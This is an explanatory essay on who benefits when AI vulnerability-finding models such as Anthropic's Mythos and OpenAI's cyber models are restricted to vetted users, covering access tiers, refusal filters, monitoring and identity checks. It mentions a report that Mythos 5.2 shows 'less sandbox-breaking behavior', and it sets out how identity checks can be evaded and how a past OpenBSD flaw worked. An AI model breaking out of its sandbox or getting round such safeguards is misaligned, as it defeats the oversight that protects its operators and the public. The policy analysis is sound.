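# Who benefits when a dual-use AI capability is restricted

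## What is restricted, and what counts as a defensive benefit

A dual-use AI capability is one that helps both attackers and defenders. The clearest example so far is skill at finding security flaws in software, since whoever finds a flaw can either repair it or break in through it. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is very good at finding such flaws, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to a group of large technology firms, a bank and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to start repairing their systems before anyone hostile had a comparable tool.

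Restricted access means releasing a capability only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. It divides defenders into insiders, such as Microsoft in this case, who can use the capability, and outsiders, who can't. Nearly everyone is an outsider, including small hospitals and most of the world's governments. But outsiders may still gain from what insiders do. If a hospital runs Windows and Microsoft fixes a flaw in it, the hospital is safer, provided it installs the update. The defensive benefit to a person or organisation is the reduction in their expected harm that results from defenders having the capability.

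### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. For example, Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and people run it on firewalls and other critical machines.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly simple procedure used to find it. Researchers at Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug, and the researchers then assigned separate copies of the model to the most promising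 files. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, ran the program to test the guess and reported any bugs it confirmed. A final copy judged whether the report was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to exchange data in numbered pieces. The receiver acknowledges the ranges of bytes that have arrived, and the OpenBSD sender kept a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start, so an attacker could send a start roughly 2^31 away from any sensible value. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and at that distance the subtraction overflowed. The start then counted as both below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which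 should be impossible. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

The OpenBSD flaw took little extra work to exploit, since anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it. Taking control of a machine is usually much harder, because modern software has several layers of protection and a crash shows only that the attacker can reach the bug. In several hundred attempts, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 only twice turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

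Next, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports by hand before sending them, and promised to publish the details within 90 plus 45 days of each report. This stage was far slower than finding the flaws. At launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, who was already spending hours every day on AI-assisted reports, many of them good.

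The OpenBSD maintainers patched the flaw quickly. Willison traced their patch to 25 March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic's announcement. It adds one check that makes the system ignore a range with an impossible start. But a patch protects nobody until the people who run the machines install it, and in the meantime attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the patch was for. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the interval before installation the patch gap. Defenders used to have a fair amount of time to install patches. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Mythos Preview, given 18 recent patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, wrote eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. The engine was running on its own, outside the full browser. Microsoft's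 automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet. Publishing a patch therefore makes people who install it quickly safer, but can leave those who are slow to install it worse off than before for a while.

The sequence also shows why one capability serves both sides. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they confirm a flaw, then differ in what they do with it. Even writing an exploit can help defenders, since a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic never trained the model specifically for these tasks and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run but concede that attackers could gain more at first. Lohn (2025) is more guarded. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense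 Balance*, he collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, considers how AI would change each, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's account of its own model is not neutral, so an evaluation by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests new AI models, is important evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

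Because puzzles test one skill at a time and a real attack needs dozens of steps in a row, the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average; Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

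The simulated networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown. This is a concern for trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems and few security staff, because their networks most resemble the simulated ones and they are least likely to be on a developer's list of partners.

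Sceptics who doubted that Mythos Preview was special were partly right, because the evidence for its lead is stronger in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pools about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In curl, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Anthropic therefore mainly withheld a lead in exploit writing, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this skill was a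 primary motive for the restriction. An outsider with a good public model could already find plenty of bugs, but would have had more trouble telling which of them mattered.

Mythos's lead was unlikely to last. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### Forms of restriction

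The simplest form of restriction is a closed list, where the developer gives access only to partners it picks. Anthropic began with such a list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the next two months lobbying the company for a place, and that by early June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

Under tiered access, users apply and have their identity verified, rather than the developer working from a list. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for a less guarded version of GPT-5.5 when Anthropic was still using its list. The 6 October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities, and individuals on a paid plan can apply with a government photo ID. Red Team Access allows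 exploit development and authorised break-in tests, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. All three tiers prohibit certain uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

A developer can also build refusals into a model that anyone may use. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model that passes high-risk security and biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filter can't detect users' intentions, and the company's head of product management for research told Axios that it would also turn away some legitimate security work.

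*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a variant that Anthropic added in August, in which Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, runs in the background of a product. The customer receives only a suggested patch or a security alert and cannot ask for an exploit. Because these customers cannot use the model directly but receive its output almost as insiders do, it is harder to divide people into insiders and outsiders.

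Export control differs in that a government limits which foreign users a developer may supply. The United States issued such a directive in June 2026.

### Four kinds of defensive benefit

Fixes to shared software reach the most people. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library used by nearly every major service that handles video, and the maintainers fixed it. Outsiders can get the fix without asking Anthropic, but they have to install it, and many are slow to do so. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often run on fixed maintenance schedules or on firmware that only the vendor can change. The owners of these systems get the fix late, after attackers have had time to study it.

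Repairs to an organisation's own code benefit far fewer people. When a bank hardens its payment system, its customers benefit but those of other banks don't, and may even be worse off if attackers move on to a less protected bank, a shift known as displacement. Organisations with access do report large gains of this sort. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported a year's worth of break-in testing done in under three weeks with models like Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also found that the number of recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search for vulnerabilities jumped at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the model.

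Better detection means noticing an attack while it is under way. One benchmark in Epoch AI's collection tests this by having a model read reports about attackers' methods and write rules that pick out the same behaviour in a computer's activity logs. Such a rule is only text, so its author could give it to everyone, but more often the author sells it. Lohn notes that the target of an attack and its defender are often different parties, since a company may buy antivirus software from one supplier and protection against denial-of-service attacks from another. Whether an outsider shares in better detection will therefore depend largely on whether it can afford a supplier with access.

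Advance warning is knowledge of what attackers will soon be able to do. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes how unevenly it spread. A British minister confirmed that the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and had already acted on the findings. Of the eight national agencies in Europe that POLITICO approached, only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. General warnings are easy to share, and the institute published its results within a week, along with advice to install updates, control access and keep logs. Specific warnings are harder to share because a detailed description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic therefore published only cryptographic hashes of many findings, short fingerprints that reveal nothing for now but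 can later prove what it knew.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying strategy differential technological development. The essay *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 formulation, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Bostrom thought it nearly impossible to stop a feasible and profitable technology for good, so he hoped instead to change the order in which technologies arrive, with defences coming before the weapons they defend against.

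A dual-use capability fits this strategy poorly, because the same model is both defence and weapon, so the two arrive together. Bostrom regarded developments that help both sides equally as neutral for security, unless countries one considers responsible get them first. The developer therefore has to choose between users, and needs a practical way to do it. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described one in 2022, which he called structured access. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people use it remotely, so that it can decide who gets in and what they may do. This does not work for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The access programmes of 2026 use structured access to pursue Bostrom's aim of getting a capability to responsible users first. They are meant to give defenders a head start, the time between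 their first use of a capability and attackers' use of an equal one.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about who should have access. Much of the disagreement is about spillover, the part of the defensive benefit that reaches outsiders. Limiting access to a short list of insiders looks defensible if a small hospital is safer because Microsoft and the Linux maintainers had Mythos Preview, but not if attackers target the hospital instead. A separate problem is who gets access first, since vetting takes time. Priority could go to those who maintain the most widely used code or to those least able to protect themselves.

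The remaining two disagreements are about time. The first is over how restriction affects attackers. It might only delay when they start using the capability, or it might slow its spread among them. The second is over what defenders will have achieved when their head start ends, as it will in either case. They may have permanently removed whole classes of flaw, or they may have worked through one long list of bugs just as the next model begins to produce another.

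## The case for giving the maintainers of shared software a head start

Anthropic holds that access should go first to the people who write the code that everyone else runs. A fairly small number of companies and volunteer projects maintain the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and code libraries that nearly all other organisations depend on. In a May 2026 progress report, Anthropic argued that repairs to its partners' code reduce the risk to the many organisations that rely on it, and so to billions of end users.

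The report's best example is wolfSSL, a code library that handles encryption on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. With a forged certificate, a fake bank site would have looked real to the bank's customers. Neither they nor the bank could easily have fixed the flaw, because it was in somebody else's code, but wolfSSL's maintainers could fix it once for everyone who installs the new version.

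The rest of the argument is that wider access increases the risk of misuse. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest way to provide the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. In May it admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Without such safeguards, a developer has to rely on knowing its users, and every organisation it adds brings more staff who might abuse the model and more accounts that somebody might steal. The benefit of adding another member falls quickly, since most organisations maintain no code that outsiders run. If the risk per member stays roughly constant while the benefit falls, the list should be short. The assumption about risk is the weaker of the two, though, because a company with tens of thousands of engineers isn't obviously safer to give access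 to than a project with three maintainers.

It also makes sense to favour organisations that can start immediately, because time is short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) repeats the forecast that rivals will match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027, and adds that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic, every early member was using the model at large scale within weeks, which few small organisations could have managed. Some outsiders accepted this reasoning, including Willison, who did not have access himself and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

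### Who got in, and when

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other members could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the credits, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Members agreed to share information with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

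The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Until then, the program had few members in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations and governments use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

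Anthropic then publicly explained for the first time how it chose the members. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Growth after that was uneven. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models later in June, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5 later returned to a smaller group of users. In August Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, one of the products that use the model without giving customers direct access to it. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

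On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as combining two routes to trusted access that had run side by side for six months. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and needed no new approval for models they already used. The entry tier, Defense Access, now accepts applications from a far wider group. The announcement text in NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among those eligible. Every tier includes a Mythos model.

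Anthropic could widen access partly because it no longer had to give every user the same abilities. It tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber challenges five times each. Its filters blocked all 50 attempts by a user outside the programme. The model completed 4 attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the Red Team figure is effectively the model's success rate without safeguards. If the test is a fair guide, a new member in the entry tier, Defense Access, adds much less risk than a Glasswing member did in April. In the Red Team tier, safety still depends mostly on choosing members well.

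Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It offered open-source projects free regular scans and began a programme that sends engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said it was giving more companies access, in the US and abroad. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can have the new model scan their code without joining the verification programme.

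### What members and Anthropic gain

Members mostly used the model on their own products. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. That helps the websites, but it also makes Cloudflare's service easier to sell. Other uses helped a member and its customers without making anyone else's software safer. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

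Security vendors have more to gain than most, because they compete with firms that Anthropic left out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were included from the first day. In August Anthropic began working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products, so those partners can offer something that excluded rivals can't. Smaller firms also advertise their admission. Cymulate, which tests companies' defences by simulating attacks, tells customers that membership of the verification programme will improve its products. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an email company in Jaipur whose chief executive announced that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". In its own statement, the company didn't disclose its access tier or what it had run so far.

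It is hard to tell how much business the restriction moves from one vendor to another. There is also a reasonable defence of it, since a small hospital with no security engineers could do little with direct access to Mythos and may be better served by a supplier that has it. But the hospital then has to pay a supplier on Anthropic's list, and the fewer suppliers on the list, the more they can charge.

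Anthropic earns revenue from the programme once the credits run out, and it bills Claude Security scans at its ordinary rates. The $100 million in credits equals only about 0.6% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, which the Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) gives as $16.3 billion. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if it sells usage at a profit. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the company also learns how some 50 sophisticated organisations use the model.

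The restriction also helped Anthropic's reputation. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, although he believed the caution was justified. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed to go public in the same week as the June expansion. The timing is weak evidence about motives, because the company had something to announce in most weeks of 2026. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme by holding back its strongest model, which a company interested only in revenue would have been reluctant to do.

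### Objections to the selection

Anthropic's least tangible gain is a say over who is protected, which is also what its critics object to most. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie object that a private company is deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure get defended first. If the company overlooks something in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed will have had no say in its decision.

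The charge that Anthropic chose members arbitrarily was strongest in April, when it had published no criteria for membership, as Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out. The figure of 100 million people is only a partial answer, because Anthropic gave it after choosing the members and based it on its own estimates. It also applies only to "most" members, so it doesn't explain why the others were chosen. An organisation that Anthropic turned down could not have used the figure to contest the decision.

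The test also fits the original argument imperfectly, because it measures how many people an attack would harm, which can differ from how many a repair would protect. For Microsoft the two numbers are nearly equal, since its customers run its code. But a large bank or water company that repairs its own systems protects only its own customers, even if it serves millions of people. There may be other good reasons to include such organisations, but the argument that repairs protect everyone doesn't apply to them.

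Even so, any sensible ranking would put Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation near the top. Schneier and Lie agree that it makes sense to start with the largest vendors. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes a lot of widely used software, so the largest vendors can use the model to patch before adversaries catch up. The selection was therefore more arbitrary near the cut-off, where Anthropic had to choose between many plausible candidates, than among the largest vendors, where the choice mattered most. Published eligibility rules have since reduced the problem for the lower tiers, but the organisations that Anthropic picked without published criteria kept their access and moved to the top tier.

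Schneier and Lie also worry about what the early list left out. Industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software are less like the training data, so Mythos is probably weaker there when generalists use it. An attacker who knows the field could make up for that weakness. They therefore want access for specialists such as control-systems engineers and researchers in medical device security. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by adding power, water and healthcare organisations in June and later sending its own engineers to infrastructure operators.

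Another complaint is that the programme favoured large American firms. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and should be included. This is awkward for Anthropic because Nasscom accepts the company's principle and objects to how the company applied it. The usual reply, that a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects people in India too, holds for Windows but not for code that Indian firms maintain and no Glasswing member has examined. The June expansion included India, although Anthropic did not name the recipients.

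The tilt toward American organisations was also partly deliberate. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. It now reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government. The government's involvement weakens the complaint that one company decides alone, but does little to reassure foreign organisations.

Outsiders also had trouble checking whether the model justified such treatment. In April Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier and Lie replied that this left out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, and compared the published successes to a highlight reel. In May Anthropic reported a review of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Nearly all the reviewers came from six outside security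 firms. They found that about 91% of the findings were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. This largely answers the question about false alarms, at least for open-source code, though Anthropic still chose what to publish.

Anthropic has a fair excuse for keeping unpatched flaws secret. Its *About this dashboard* explains how readers can check findings, once published, against hashes it posted earlier, but a matching hash can't show whether the published findings are typical. Members' results are even harder to verify, because the October total of at least 129,000 flaws comes from 33 survey reports by organisations that classified their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which no outsider can currently test.

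In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic thought would need access. Anthropic's concession is the strongest limit on the case for a short list, because if repairs by a few maintainers were enough to protect everyone, the others would not need the model. Anthropic evidently regards the short list as a first step, with wider access to follow as safeguards improve.

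## The case for wide access, with or without identity checks

OpenAI's case for wide access starts with the defenders whom a short list would exclude. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says that anyone who can show they are a legitimate defender should qualify, and that it should judge this by objective criteria such as a verified identity, automating the process over time. The company does not think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

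Others object to both identity checks and refusals. They expect attackers to get the capability anyway, so they think these measures mostly hinder honest people.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's ordinary models then refused less of their security work. In April, OpenAI expanded the program, intending it for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Glasswing had about 50 members. The expansion also added higher tiers with a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. But OpenAI gave that model first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

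Later that month OpenAI published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls the approach "controlled acceleration". OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a small list of selected organisations. It argues that advanced cyber capability will almost certainly spread around the world, because techniques leak, competitors adapt and open-source models improve, and that mid-range models already help criminals. In its view, a developer can't prevent this for long, but it can influence how many defenders are ready in time. OpenAI therefore wants to equip defenders quickly, with stricter vetting for more powerful or permissive models, and to keep the ability to monitor users and cut them off.

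The plan is less egalitarian than Matin's remark. OpenAI says it will prioritize firms whose work can protect thousands or millions of other users, such as cloud providers and large security vendors. Anthropic started with Microsoft and Apple for a similar reason. The main difference in April was that a defender on neither company's priority list could at least apply to OpenAI.

In May OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), that the model was roughly on par with Mythos Preview. In June OpenAI released a full version, again in limited release, and started a scheme for security vendors to build its models into their products. In August it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red.

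### What each tier permits and demands

A separate system screens security requests to OpenAI's public models and blocks those that look risky, and the models are also trained to refuse some requests themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but not the model's own refusals. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its users may develop exploits and attack systems they have permission to test.

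OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the same division with an earlier model. A user asked for a working exploit for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been public for five months, and a defender might want the exploit to check that a patch works. The default GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking a live site and tested it on a local server.

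In August OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together, getting around login checks and gaining administrator rights. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue access therefore adds almost nothing for this kind of work. The gap between Sol with Blue access and GPT-5.6-Cyber is mainly in what they refuse, since Sol with Blue access did better on one of OpenAI's harder exploit-writing benchmarks. That result also means Sol with Blue access can't be refusing nearly all exploit writing, so the 2.0% probably depends a lot on which requests OpenAI chose.

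Users of both tiers have to verify their identity, confirm in a legal statement that their work is authorised, keep to approved uses and accept monitoring. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal. Monitoring can be an obstacle for some defenders. An organisation with confidential code may have good reasons to want OpenAI to keep no records, but OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers who want this.

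Defenders can also benefit without joining. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved partners may use either tier in security products and managed services they sell to others.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that by September thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, and that OpenAI had promised $1 billion in credits, mostly for essential services. Daybreak was about ten times the size of Glasswing in June, but it still reached only a small fraction of the defenders Anthropic expects to need such tools.

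### Who gets the strongest model

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger security model and a version of its general-purpose flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting a specified flaw in a remote target, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates the new model Critical for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating of High.

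At first, only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says that organisations need approval in addition to Red membership. It lists a price of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, slightly less than Anthropic charged Glasswing members. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI also tightened its identity and account requirements and had the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work.

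Organisations that had already passed OpenAI's strictest vetting therefore had to wait for OpenAI to choose among them, which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark about picking winners. It fits better with the action plan, in which OpenAI said that vetting would become stricter as models became more powerful. The Next Web defends OpenAI's consistency in a similar case. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Daybreak three days after delaying Astra, whose cyber capability it feared might be critical. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be below the Critical threshold, so the release was less of a reversal than it looked.

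OpenAI's rule is coherent, but it provides wide access only below the highest level of capability. GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber also went to selected users first. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, and a delay of a few weeks would do them little harm. But if rivals catch up as fast as Anthropic expects, a delay of several months would use up much of the head start.

By October the two companies had similar arrangements. Anthropic's entry tier also admits individuals with a photo ID, and both companies reserve most exploit development for a more carefully vetted group. OpenAI is somewhat more open at that level, because individuals can apply for Red, while Anthropic's Red Team Access is only for organisations.

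### What additional users contribute

The experience of Max Justicz suggests that extending access beyond a short list does more good than the argument for such a list assumed. Part of that argument was that additional members add little, because most organisations maintain no code that outsiders run. Justicz is chief technology officer of the startup Charge Robotics and does security work as a hobby. Fernholz reports, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that Justicz used Daybreak Blue to point GPT-5.6 Sol at some code in which he had once found a bug, and asked for others at least as bad. Two hours later he had a flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and issued a patch.

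Justicz would not have been on any sensible short list for access, yet everyone who installs the patch benefits because he had it. An additional user can be valuable because of the code they choose to examine, even if they maintain none of it. But Justicz knew where to look and spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, so most people who could pass an identity check would not have done as well.

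OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik RouterOS, an operating system for network routers. The agency then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about how wide access should be, since a national agency would also have a strong claim to access if only a short list of users were approved.

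More users also means more reports, and maintainers already struggle with the ones they get. Experts can produce good reports with AI. When two European Union cybersecurity bodies used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. Reports from thousands of hobbyists would probably be worse.

A developer can also have more code examined by running the search itself, without giving anybody access. OpenAI did this for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found 948 potential vulnerabilities for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. If developers paid for enough of these searches, the case for wide access would be weaker. But they would still have to choose which code to search, and they are unlikely to know about every neglected program that a hobbyist or a Polish agency knows about. They would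 also have to be willing to spend the money. Fernholz points out that OpenAI spent about five times as much on a single problem in fluid dynamics.

### Where identity checks fail

An identity check establishes who a person is, which is only weak evidence of what they will do. Justicz says he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. A check that easy hardly burdens an honest hobbyist, but it also does little to stop a criminal with somebody else's documents. Some attackers could pass under their own names, and thieves can take over the account of someone OpenAI has already approved.

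OpenAI supplements the initial check with hardware keys, which make accounts harder to steal, and monitoring, which lets the company notice abuse and withdraw access. Knowing a user's name also deters people who could face prosecution. It does much less to deter hackers who work for a government or live where the police leave them alone, and these include some of the attackers that defenders worry about most.

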